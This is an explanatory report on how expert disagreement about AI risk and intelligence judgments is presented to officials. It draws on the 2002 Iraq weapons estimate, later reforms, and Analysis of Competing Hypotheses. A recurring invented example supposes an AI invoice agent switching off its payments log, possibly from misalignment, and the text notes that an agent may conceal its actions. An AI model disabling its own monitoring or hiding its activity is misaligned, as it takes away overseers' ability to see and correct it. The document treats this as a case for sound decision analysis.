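# Presenting rival hypotheses about AI risk to decision-makers

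## How a dispute among experts becomes one story in a briefing

Governments have begun to write laws, budgets and emergency plans for artificial intelligence, and the experts who advise them disagree about basic questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it could be. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Experts also disagree about whether an AI system could come to operate beyond anyone's control. Some consider this implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously, according to a summary of the same review by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

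Officials rarely have time to consider the whole range of expert views. In the United States Congress, the average legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas every day. A dispute reaches the staffer as a page or two of text or a ten-minute conversation, and it tends to become a single account along the way.

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from intelligence agencies, which have faced it for much longer. A hypothesis is a possible explanation of what has happened or a possible account of what will happen. A single-narrative failure is a decision based on one explanation when the evidence available at the time also supported others. The definition doesn't depend on the outcome, so an official can commit such a failure and still turn out to be right.

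For example, on 4 October 1973 the American intelligence agencies jointly reported that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours remained unlikely, while noting a build-up of Syrian forces near the Golan Heights and military exercises in Egypt. War broke out two days later. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reproduces the reports and the inquest that followed. William Colby, then head of the CIA, accepted that the problem was more a lack of interpretation than a lack of facts. The troop movements could have meant an exercise, a defensive alert or a coming attack, and the agencies had settled on the harmless explanations.

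### The remedies and their names

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure meant to make analysts' reasoning visible and less biased. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* justifies such procedures on the grounds that events are complex, information is ambiguous and the human mind is limited. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix. Devil's advocacy dates from the sixteenth century, when Pope Sixtus V created the office to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The role requires a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the argument.

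"Red team" has two meanings, and people who work on AI mostly use the newer one. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The name later passed to groups that challenge their own side's assumptions. In this older sense, a red-team cell is a group inside or beside an organisation that challenges its assessments. In AI, red-teaming usually means attacking a model to find its faults, often by provoking it into undesired or incorrect responses, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) puts it. The two activities are largely separate, so a company can attack its model for months without anybody questioning what the company believes about how dangerous such models are.

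### Four places to lose a hypothesis

A rival hypothesis can disappear at four stages between the experts and the decision:

1. Nobody raises it.
2. Somebody raises it, but nobody tests it against the evidence.
3. Analysts test it, but it drops out of the summary.
4. It reaches the official and changes nothing.

This report assesses every case that follows against these stages. It matters which stage failed, because a red-team cell can supply a hypothesis nobody had thought of but can do little to stop an editor from deleting it from the front page.

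Analysts have reasons not to raise a second hypothesis at all. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) describe one of them in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*. Suppose that in spring 2012 an analyst thinks it 60 per cent likely that Bashar al-Assad will still govern Syria at the end of the year. If her superiors count correct predictions, saying flatly that he will stay earns her 0.6 points on average. Reporting her 60/40 estimate, which earns 0.6 points if he stays and 0.4 if he goes, averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This scoring rule penalises candour, but other rules reward it. The Brier score, a standard grade for probability forecasts, can be calculated as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Her 60/40 estimate would average 0.24 under that rule, and the flat prediction 0.40.

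Concern for reputation also discourages experts from saying they don't know. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) built a formal model of an expert who cares mainly about looking competent. Not all experts in the model are competent, not all questions are answerable, and only a competent expert facing an answerable question learns anything. If, for illustration, half of experts are competent, half of questions are answerable, and everyone is honest, then every expert who gives an answer is competent, but only a third of those who say "I don't know" are. Admitting ignorance therefore damages even a competent expert's reputation.

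In a mathematical model of expert advice, checking predictions afterwards does not get experts to admit when they don't know. An expert who guesses wrong looks uninformed, but saying "I don't know" would have given the same impression, and the guess might have been right. It helps if the decision-maker can later find out whether the question was answerable at all, for example by consulting several experts. A competent expert can tell that a question has no answer yet, and will admit it if someone is going to check. This result has no field data behind it, but it explains why a track record alone may not make experts candid.

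Finished intelligence estimates largely fit these incentives. Friedman and Zeckhauser read 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American agencies, from 1964 to 1994. In 200 of them, or 53 per cent, the drafters examined a single possibility and explained no alternative. They considered three or more possibilities in only 30 per cent. The count does not distinguish hypotheses that nobody raised from those that somebody cut, and in some of the 200 the evidence may have supported only one possibility.

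Testing a hypothesis takes time. In almost all their unclassified interviews for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce heard that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially on short deadlines. Officials had cited deadlines as an objection in 1974, when Colby's staff asked them about a permanent devil's advocate. Agreement among colleagues also discourages testing. Marchio records that Richard Shryock, who led several inquiries into intelligence failures in those years, named three hazards for analysts: preconceptions, a consensus that reinforces itself, and absorption in the daily flow of reports. All three make it easy to write that an attack cannot be ruled out and move on without asking what one would expect to see if an attack were coming.

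Disagreement can also be lost in the summary. An intelligence estimate opens with a short list of key judgments, often the only part officials read, and its drafters feel pressure to take a clear line. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) recalls a British study of genetically modified crops in which he and colleagues mapped how the ranking of policy options changed with each adviser's assumptions. Civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them when she saw them. Stirling concludes that the obstacle was the people around the decision-maker. This is only one episode, and Stirling is arguing for this kind of advice. Senior advisers can also keep alternative views from a leader. In 1970 the CIA's director sent Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, an early attempt at alternative analysis on Soviet weapons, intended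 for President Nixon. Kissinger thought it too much of a general essay and never forwarded it. Three years later he was asking William Colby of the CIA for alternative interpretations without "consensus language".

Advocates from outside government also have a reason to present a single message, since they may get only one meeting with an official and one message is easier to remember than three. Fischhoff (2012), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, describes how this puts careful experts at a disadvantage, because their advice can be so hesitant that overstated claims displace it.

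A hypothesis that reaches an official may still be worded too vaguely to use. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to found the profession of intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, according to Fischhoff. Even clear information can fail to persuade. Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* reports a field experiment in a state legislature, in which briefings won over legislators already disposed to support a bill but did not convince those who were unlikely to support it. The briefings concerned the merits of bills, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about presenting rival hypotheses. Artner and colleagues write that some readers of intelligence may value material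 they can use in policy disputes at least as much as good analysis.

An official who hears a rival hypothesis and changes nothing has not necessarily made a mistake, because whether the hypothesis should have changed the decision depends on what was at stake.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to process invoices, and the agent switches off the log that records its actions. Engineers offer three explanations. Somebody may have set the agent's permissions wrongly (60 per cent) or worded an instruction so loosely that it seemed to cover the log (30 per cent). The third possibility (10 per cent) is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. If the agent is misaligned, it will probably evade monitoring again, somewhere more important. The ministry can correct the settings and keep using the agent, or suspend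 it and investigate. All the figures are invented.

| Explanation | Probability | Cost of patching | Cost of suspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong permissions | 60% | 1 | 6 |
| Loose instruction | 30% | 2 | 6 |
| Misalignment | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 11.2 | 7.4 |

If a briefing includes only the most likely explanation, patching looks like the obvious choice, with a loss of 1 against 6 for suspending. When all three explanations are included, suspending has the smaller loss, 7.4 against 11.2 for patching. Friedman and Zeckhauser call the underlying mistake consequence neglect, which means ranking possibilities by likelihood alone, even though the importance of each is its likelihood multiplied by its consequences.

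Leaving out misalignment also removes any apparent reason to pay for a test, because patching is best under both remaining explanations. With all three explanations included, learning the true one before choosing is worth up to 4.2 million to the ministry. It would patch under the first two and suspend under misalignment, at an average cost of 3.2 million.

Leaving out the loose instruction instead does no harm, even though it is three times as likely as misalignment. When the other two probabilities are scaled up to fill the gap, suspending is still the best policy, at 8.0 against 15.1. An omission is harmless when the same policy comes out best with or without the missing hypothesis. Even misalignment could be left out safely if patching a misaligned agent cost less than 62 million, or if the probability of misalignment were below about 5.5 per cent and the other two hypotheses kept their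 proportions. The minister could not tell from the word "unlikely" whether the probability was above or below that figure.

Some of the officials Colby's staff interviewed in 1974 had reached a similar rule without the calculation. A former head of CIA analysis thought a formal challenge was worthwhile, if ever, when the minority view would have very serious consequences if it came true. In practice, whoever shortens the briefing may be able to estimate the probabilities fairly well but not the consequences, which depend on what the official being briefed is responsible for.

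### The case against listing every view

Many experienced people have thought that presenting rival views to decision-makers could do more harm than giving them a single story. If a briefing gives one paragraph to a view held by a handful of experts and another to a view held by nearly all of them, the reader sees two equal camps, an error known as false balance. Several of the officials in Marchio's account feared something like it. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do, except worry, with a devil's advocate's position that the analysts had no grounds for thinking correct. George Carver, a senior CIA official, warned of "confusing policymakers" and thought it rash to assume that majorities are always wrong. Others objected that a person playing devil's advocate drifts towards extremes, and that everyone discounts his arguments because they know he is playing a role.

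Alarm can also distort a minority hypothesis. In October 2005, when avian flu threatened, a survey asked public health experts and technology experts for the probability that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10 per cent. The technology experts gave higher figures, and Fischhoff suspects that they mistook the health experts' concern for a high probability. Uncertainty can also serve as an excuse for inaction. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, and an official who would rather not act can always point to a list of unresolved views. This objection is serious for AI because waiting for firm evidence carries its own risks.

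Much of the objection applies to lists without probabilities, because a fringe view marked "2 per cent" does not appear to have equal standing with the main view. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that 18 per cent of the estimates they read set out a range of outcomes without indicating how likely each was. Their model of better practice is a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, which showed four scenarios in one figure, each with two or three bullet points and a rough probability.

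Stirling would resist that remedy, because he argues that experts too often treat what they do not know as measurable risk. Where experts disagree about how to frame the question, he thinks a briefing should set out each interpretation and its assumptions. His objection matters for AI because experts often dispute the probability of misalignment itself. The invoice example suggests a partial solution. If the ministry's experts put misalignment anywhere between 1 and 4 per cent, it can patch the agent whoever is right, and the briefing can leave out their disagreement. If their estimates range from 1 to 40 per cent, the choice depends on which expert the minister believes, so she needs to see the range and the reasons for it.

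## The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons and the reforms that followed

In autumn 2002 Congress was debating whether to authorise a war against Iraq, largely because of the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that Saddam Hussein might be hiding. The American intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to those weapons, and four senators on the intelligence committee wrote letters asking for one. An estimate usually takes three to six months, but the drafters began this one on 12 September and printed it on 1 October.

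After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent a year working out what had gone wrong, interviewing more than 200 people and obtaining over 30,000 pages of documents. The committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) shows how several rival hypotheses moved through the agencies and where each one disappeared.

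### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, each 81 millimetres wide and 900 millimetres long. Such tubes can serve as rotors in a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The CIA reported on 10 April that the tubes had "little use" for anything else.

Analysts at the Department of Energy, the government's experts on nuclear technology, disagreed the next day. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and the Iraqi buyers were haggling over the price with several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret one. By August the Energy analysts had a better explanation, which was that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq had told United Nations inspectors years earlier that it made 81-millimetre rockets from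 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, and it had 66,737 of them in stock in 1996.

The match with the rocket tubes is a good example of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Dimensions that agree to a fraction of a millimetre would be expected if Iraq wanted rockets, but a strange coincidence if it wanted centrifuges. Much of the CIA's evidence was weaker. Its analysts pointed out that Iraq was buying through intermediaries in other countries, but sanctions barred Iraq from importing any military goods, so it had to hide the purchase whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. They also had a report that Saddam Hussein was following the purchase personally, but it did not include his reason.

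Inside the CIA, the rocket hypothesis was lost at stage 2 because the agency never tested it fairly. In September 2002 the CIA asked outside contractors to assess the tubes, supplied all the material, and received their paper a day later. The contractors did not discuss the data with the Energy Department. The estimate also cited the army's experts on ground weapons, who thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But their Iraq analyst had read none of the Energy Department's reports and did not know the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying, which used identical tubes.

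It was also lost at stage 3, as reports went up to policymakers. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine more reports on the tubes, most of them only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere in the government could not read them and object. George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that until then he could only have given the president his own agency's view.

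### Where the dissents stood in the estimate

Analysts from all the agencies met for a day on 25 September to argue over the draft. The agencies that weigh every kind of intelligence split evenly over the tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought they were probably for rockets. The estimate nevertheless attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies", because the agencies that intercept communications and interpret satellite images had sided with the CIA. A reader would have taken "most" as a measure of expert opinion, although two of the votes came from agencies that do not do this kind of analysis.

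The dissents were fairly easy to find. In *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the declassified version of the estimate's summary, the Energy Department's view appears in brackets directly after the majority's view of the tubes. Energy accepted for other reasons that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and disputed only the majority's view of the tubes. The State Department went further. Its two-paragraph dissent closes the main text of the key judgments, and a note in the opening paragraph directs the reader to it. State believed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but did not think his activities added up to "a compelling case" for a full programme. It said the evidence was inadequate to support the majority's judgment but did not claim that the programme was absent, which would have been easier to put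 in a headline.

Another of State's objections was misplaced. The body of the estimate repeated reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which State considered "highly dubious". When the staff moved the discussion of the tubes into an annex, they split State's text in two, and the sentence about uranium went to the annex with the tubes. The claim appeared on page 24 and the objection on page 84, under a heading about a different subject. State's own analysts didn't notice. This loss also belongs to stage 3, although it was accidental.

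The estimate omitted the most important rival hypothesis, that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and could not prove it. The key judgments stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and no agency dissented. It was reasonable to suspect that some weapons remained, because Iraq had owned them before 1991, had lied to inspectors about them, and could not account for all of them afterwards. But the Senate committee found no sign that anyone had seriously considered other explanations for the gaps in Iraq's accounts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate told the committee's staff that no outside experts had reviewed the draft because they would only have been an "amen chorus".

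Because they assumed that Iraq had weapons, analysts and collectors tended to dismiss sources who denied it as lying or uninformed, and to attribute the shortage of firm evidence to Iraqi concealment. Collectors had instructions to find out where the weapons were and how many there were, but not whether they existed. The agencies had red teams and devil's advocates for such cases but did not use them. This is a stage 1 failure, and dissent notes do not protect against it because they depend on someone already disagreeing.

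Some judgments also rested on a chain of earlier ones, a fault the committee called layering. Analysts took a certain kind of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From the truck they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and largely on that basis they judged that it had resumed production and held up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. If each of three such steps were 70 per cent likely given the one before, each might look sound to the analyst who added it, but the probability of the whole chain would be about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

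### What the public version left out

On 4 October the CIA released an unclassified white paper with nearly the same layout as the estimate. Members of Congress had wanted a text to refer to in the floor debates on the war resolution, according to NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. Although the differences between the two documents were short, they had a large effect.

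| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tubes | Most agencies say centrifuges; Energy and State disagree by name | "Some" specialists think conventional weapons; no agency named |
| Rebuilding of the nuclear programme | Most agencies say yes; State explains why it disagrees | "Most analysts" say yes; no opposing view |
| Purpose of a small unmanned aircraft | Probably biological attack; Air Force thinks mainly reconnaissance | "Most analysts" say probably biological attack; no opposing view |
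| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes; no caveat |

On the nuclear programme and the aircraft, the white paper's only sign of dissent was the word "most". It withheld the dissenters' names in two disputes, over the tubes and the aircraft, and in both they included the government's leading experts on the subject. The editors also removed "we judge" and "we assess" throughout, which presented opinions as facts. They added to a sentence about biological weapons that Iraq could use them "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", but left out the conditions that the estimate had attached to that possibility.

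The officials responsible gave the committee ordinary reasons. One had told his staff to avoid "we" because he did not yet know which part of the government would publish the paper, and a "we" with no author would look odd. Yet a 1998 white paper on the same subject had conveyed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Others said they never revealed disagreements between agencies in public documents, because Iraq might learn which cover story the Americans would believe. That rule made little sense for the tubes, though it may be sensible in general, because Iraq had offered the rocket explanation to inspectors in 1996 and *The New York Times* had described the dispute among American agencies three weeks before the white paper came out.

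The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and described the result as misrepresentation of intelligence by the intelligence community itself. The public could not compare them until the government released the key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion. These omissions are all stage 3 losses.

### Who read the dissents

Congress received the classified estimate on the evening of 1 October, and several senators asked about its qualifications at a closed hearing the next day. There is little evidence of how many legislators read the full text. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the summary. How many read the summary itself matters more, because it contained the main dissents, but nobody seems to know. A legislator who relied on the white paper could not have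 learned that State rejected the nuclear judgment.

President Bush received a one-page summary. According to a 2006 report in *National Journal*, it told him that State and Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. If the report is right, the rival hypothesis reached the president and was lost at stage 4. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, he called the tubes suitable for making nuclear weapons and repeated the claim about African uranium, without mentioning that either was disputed.

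What else the president read is less clear, because the White House refused to show the Senate committee his daily intelligence briefs. The committee did learn that in December 2002 the CIA sent him a review of Iraq's weapons declaration to the United Nations, labelled as the analysis of the United States. The State and Energy departments had no chance to comment on the review, and it left out their views on the tubes and on African uranium.

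It is hard to say whether the missing dissents changed the decision to go to war. Under the rule in the invoice example, an omission matters only if including the missing hypothesis would have changed the best choice. State's dissent could well have mattered to a senator who most feared an Iraqi nuclear bomb. It would have mattered less to a senator who thought chemical and biological weapons were reason enough for war, because the agencies offered no alternative view on those.

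### What the inquiries blamed

The Senate committee attributed most of the failure to groupthink, the tendency of group members to adjust their opinions to what they take to be the consensus. It also blamed managers for not making analysts question their assumptions. It found that the agencies had no human sources of their own on Iraq's weapons after the inspectors left in 1998, and it found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments.

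Several analysts blamed the deadline. One at the State Department said that the agencies had failed to coordinate the key judgments, which worried him because many people read only that section. Another disagreed with the estimate's view of the unmanned aircraft but did not join the Air Force's dissent, probably, he thought, because the process moved so fast. The committee accepted that more time might have removed minor errors, but not that it would have corrected the basic ones. The interviews mostly support this, since many of the same analysts said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions.

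A commission appointed by President Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005. It blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The commissioners had seen some of the daily briefs that the White House withheld from the Senate, and they found them more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. The briefs' striking headlines and frequent repetition could make a few sources look like many. This suggests that a careful estimate can do little for a reader who has already read a year of confident one-page items on the same subject.

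Other scholars think both inquiries were wrong to focus on the analysis. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, review criticism going back to the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued in 1978 that decision-makers usually make the worst mistakes. An exchange from before the war supports the critics. An American official had met the Iraqi engineer, code-named Curve Ball, who was the main source for the claim about mobile biological weapons plants, and questioned his credibility. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". If the manager was right, better analysis would have improved the record without changing the decision. The two explanations are compatible, because analysts may have failed to raise a hypothesis that policymakers would have ignored anyway.

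### The new rules

In December 2004, before the commission reported, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which put a Director of National Intelligence above all the agencies. One section requires the director to make somebody responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis (commonly called "red-team analysis") "as appropriate". Another calls for an official to check whether finished reports express their uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumption, and include alternatives "where appropriate". The law does not define when an alternative is appropriate, and in 2002 almost nobody in the agencies thought one was needed for chemical weapons.

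The director's office turned these duties into Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. Two of the nine analytic standards in the 2015 version bear directly on rival hypotheses. Analysts must explain the uncertainty in their major judgments and include an analysis of alternatives. The directive also gives probability terms numerical ranges, which Sherman Kent's colleagues lacked in 1951. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "unlikely" 20 to 45, and "very unlikely" 5 to 20. In the invoice example, the decision changed at a probability of about 5.5 per cent, so the minister would have learned almost everything she needed from the phrase "very unlikely".

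The 2002 estimate suggests that obvious rules can still be worth writing down, though critics say that analysts followed most of these principles long before 2004, or that they are too obvious to help. The estimate's sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" breaks the standard on uncertainty, and two CIA analysts later told the Senate staff that it should have begun with "we assess" or "we judge".

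### Can anyone apply the standards consistently?

An office under the director grades finished reports against Directive 203. The grades are useful only if two people grading the same report would roughly agree. Marcoci and colleagues believed they were the first to test empirically whether graders do.

Forty-one postgraduate students in London used a slightly simplified version of the official grading scale, with eight criteria, to grade 27 reports on invented reasoning problems. Three students graded each report, and their agreement was poor. On a scale from 0 (no consistency between graders) to 1 (perfect consistency), it was 0.29 when all criteria counted equally and about 0 when some counted more than others. The students' grades also correlated only weakly with those of experienced evaluators who knew the problems well (0.29 with equal weights).

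For a second experiment, the researchers recruited 36 new students and added 45 minutes of training, in which groups of two or three graded a practice report together and had to agree on the result. Each student then graded one of 13 reports alone. With equal weights, consistency and the correlation with the experienced evaluators both rose to 0.61. The students agreed more on whether a report explained its uncertainty and considered alternatives. They still disagreed about how well it described its sources, whether its judgments were accurate and whether its argument was logical.

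The researchers call this cautiously good news for the directive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure for consistency comes from only ten reports, and its margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had chosen the 13 reports that produced the least agreement the first time, so some improvement was likely without any training. The students who graded the same report had trained in the same group, so they may have learned to agree with one another without learning a standard that a different group would share. Real evaluators have more training and work in pairs, with a third person checking, which should help. The experiments did not examine whether reports that meet the standards are more often right.

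That question matters most to an official. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the reforms, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed the agencies were getting better. If the data were grades against the directive, they showed that analysts were following the rules more closely, which is useful to know, but not that their judgments were more accurate.

### RAND's pilot study

The directive also tells analysts to use methods that reveal and reduce bias, and the agencies have promoted structured analytic techniques for this purpose. In 2014, Artner and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found that no agency they spoke to routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work. They tried out one way to measure this, by reading finished reports.

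| Sample | Reports | Reports showing a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 |

A decade after the reforms began, 29 per cent of the reports showed a technique, and three of those 18 reports had it only in a box or an appendix. The most common technique was a set of alternative scenarios. None of the papers described was built on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, although analysts may have used it in their research without mentioning it.

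The three authors judged quality themselves, by reading each report against the 2007 version of Directive 203. Both groups of reports were mixed but generally successful. Reports that used a technique were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at making their logic clear, and clearly better at considering alternatives. Reports without one mostly presented a consensus view and assumed that current trends would continue. The advantage on alternatives is to be expected, since a report built on several scenarios will almost certainly score well for including them.

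One of the better papers identified four assumptions behind a widely held view, set out the evidence for and against each, and examined what would follow if that assumption were wrong. Another gave two teams' competing accounts of a country's political future, but left unclear whether the analysts really disagreed or were doing an exercise. An official would need to know, because a view that a serious expert holds deserves more weight than one argued for practice. The authors also doubted that senior officials would have time to follow papers built entirely around a technique, and suggested keeping some of them for internal use. That could help analysts find and test hypotheses, but somebody would still have to add the ones that survived testing to the version that officials read.

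RAND said the pilot offered no definitive conclusions about the value of the techniques. The sample was small, and RAND did not intend it to represent the agencies' work as a whole. The readers could not always tell whether an analyst had used a technique, or whether the report would have come out the same without it. They judged quality for themselves and did not check whether any report proved accurate.

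The pilot also provides almost no evidence on whether structured techniques prevent mistakes like the one in 2002 that led to the reforms. All 18 reports used the techniques mainly on what intelligence officers call mysteries, future events that nobody can yet know. Whether Iraq had chemical weapons was instead a puzzle, a question of present fact with a definite answer.

### Why counting failures does not help

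Counting disasters before and after 2004 would be a badly biased way to judge the reforms, because failures become public through wars and inquiries while successes usually stay secret. An agency that talked a president out of a mistake by raising a second explanation could seldom describe the episode without exposing its sources. A successful warning can even look like an error, since the enemy may call off its attack once the government mobilises. The count would also miss cases where an agency wrongly presented only one explanation but things happened to turn out well.

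The count also has no comparison group, because the reforms applied to all the agencies at once. Over the same years the agencies changed how they shared information, trained their staff and collected intelligence. An agency with good sources inside a weapons programme will make fewer mistakes about it than one with none, even if its analysts reason as they did in 2002.

Major failures are so rare that chance alone could hide a real improvement. If they occurred at random, averaging three per decade, and the reforms cut that average to two, there would still be about a 41 per cent chance that the decade after the reforms had at least as many failures as the decade before. A fall in the count would be almost as hard to interpret, since luck or better intelligence collection could produce it.

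Individual judgments are far more common than disasters, and some scholars argue that agencies could score those judgments for accuracy once the outcomes are known. Artner and colleagues suggest checking whether a technique pointed analysts towards the truth on factual questions that the agencies could not answer at the time but can now. They also propose controlled experiments in which one group of analysts uses a technique on a problem and a comparable group works on the same problem without it.

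## Experiments on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and other structured techniques

Psychologists have run several controlled experiments of the kind RAND proposed. Most tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach. People who used ACH were better at recognising which evidence mattered, but their conclusions were no more accurate than other people's, partly because of the method's arithmetic.

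### The eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, set out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a 1999 book chapter. He thought most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, find that the evidence supports it and stop there, without noticing that the same evidence also supports other answers. Few people can keep several hypotheses in mind at once, so he had analysts write them down.

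In the example of the invoice agent that switched off its log, the engineers' explanations were wrong permissions (60 per cent), a loose instruction (30 per cent) and misalignment (10 per cent). Listing such hypotheses is step 1 of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Heuer wanted a group of people with different backgrounds to do it, and to keep any hypothesis that merely lacks evidence until something disproves it. His standard example is deception, since a competent deceiver leaves few traces. In 1998 the American agencies saw no indication that India was about to test nuclear weapons, and India tested them. Heuer advised asking whether one could realistically expect to see signs of a test that India was trying to hide. The same question applies to an AI agent that may be able to conceal what it is doing.

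In step 2 the analyst lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything conspicuously missing. Suppose the engineers discover five things, all invented here:

1. Somebody edited the agent's permissions the day before.
2. Another program with the same permissions also stopped logging.
3. The agent's instructions told it to avoid anything that slowed down payments.
4. The log stopped in the middle of a batch, hours after the edit.
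5. Only the payments log stopped, and the agent's other logs kept running.

In step 3, the analyst fills in the matrix one item of evidence at a time, rating how well the item fits each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The percentages in brackets, an addition to the basic method, give the chance of finding that item if the hypothesis is true. The later Bayes' rule calculation uses them.

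| Evidence | Wrong permissions | Loose instruction | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permissions edited | +2 (60%) | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) |
| 2. Second program affected | +2 (40%) | 0 (10%) | 0 (10%) |
| 3. Instruction about speed | 0 (30%) | +2 (60%) | 0 (30%) |
| 4. Stopped hours later | −1 (20%) | +1 (40%) | +1 (40%) |
| 5. Only one log stopped | +1 (40%) | −1 (20%) | +1 (40%) |
| Sum of the minuses | −1 | −1 | 0 |

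Item 4 counts against wrong permissions because a faulty setting would normally take effect at once. Item 5 counts against the loose instruction, which should have covered every log.

In step 4 the analyst rewords the hypotheses if necessary and deletes evidence that fits all of them equally well. In step 5 the analyst ranks the hypotheses by adding up only the minuses, so misalignment is ranked the most likely explanation and the other two tie. Heuer discounted the pluses because anyone can compile a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Evidence that clearly contradicts a hypothesis is harder to find, which he argued makes it more informative.

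In step 6 the analyst tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items. If the log's clock was wrong and the log actually stopped right after the edit, the minus for item 4 disappears, and the wrong-permissions hypothesis ties with misalignment. In step 7 the analyst reports the likelihood of every hypothesis to the decision-maker, along with the reasons for rejecting some. In step 8 the analyst lists future events that would change the ranking, such as the agent switching off its log again after the engineers have corrected its permissions.

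### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. One takes the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, called the prior, and multiplies it by the chance of seeing each item if that hypothesis is true. For wrong permissions this gives 0.6 × (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.003456. The same calculation gives 0.000288 for the loose instruction and 0.000096 for misalignment. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, they become 90, 7.5 and 2.5. (The multiplication assumes that, under any one hypothesis, finding one item doesn't make another more or less likely.)

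ACH therefore gives the top rank to the hypothesis that Bayes' rule ranks last. Two differences between the methods cause this, and either alone would be enough.

| Method | Wrong permissions | Loose instruction | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH score | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bayes, items 4 and 5 only, equal priors | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Bayes, items 4 and 5 only, engineers' priors | 55% | 27% | 18% |
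| Bayes, all five items, equal priors | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Bayes, all five items, engineers' priors | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

With equal priors and only the two items that earned a minus, Bayes' rule and ACH both rank misalignment first. Replacing the equal priors with what the engineers already believed puts wrong permissions first. Adding the other three items, which support one hypothesis without contradicting the rest, has the same effect.

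The disagreement would change what the ministry does. If the probability of misalignment is 2.5 per cent, correcting the settings costs 3.55 million on average and suspending the agent costs 6.35 million. But a minister who heard that misalignment was the most likely explanation would suspend the agent.

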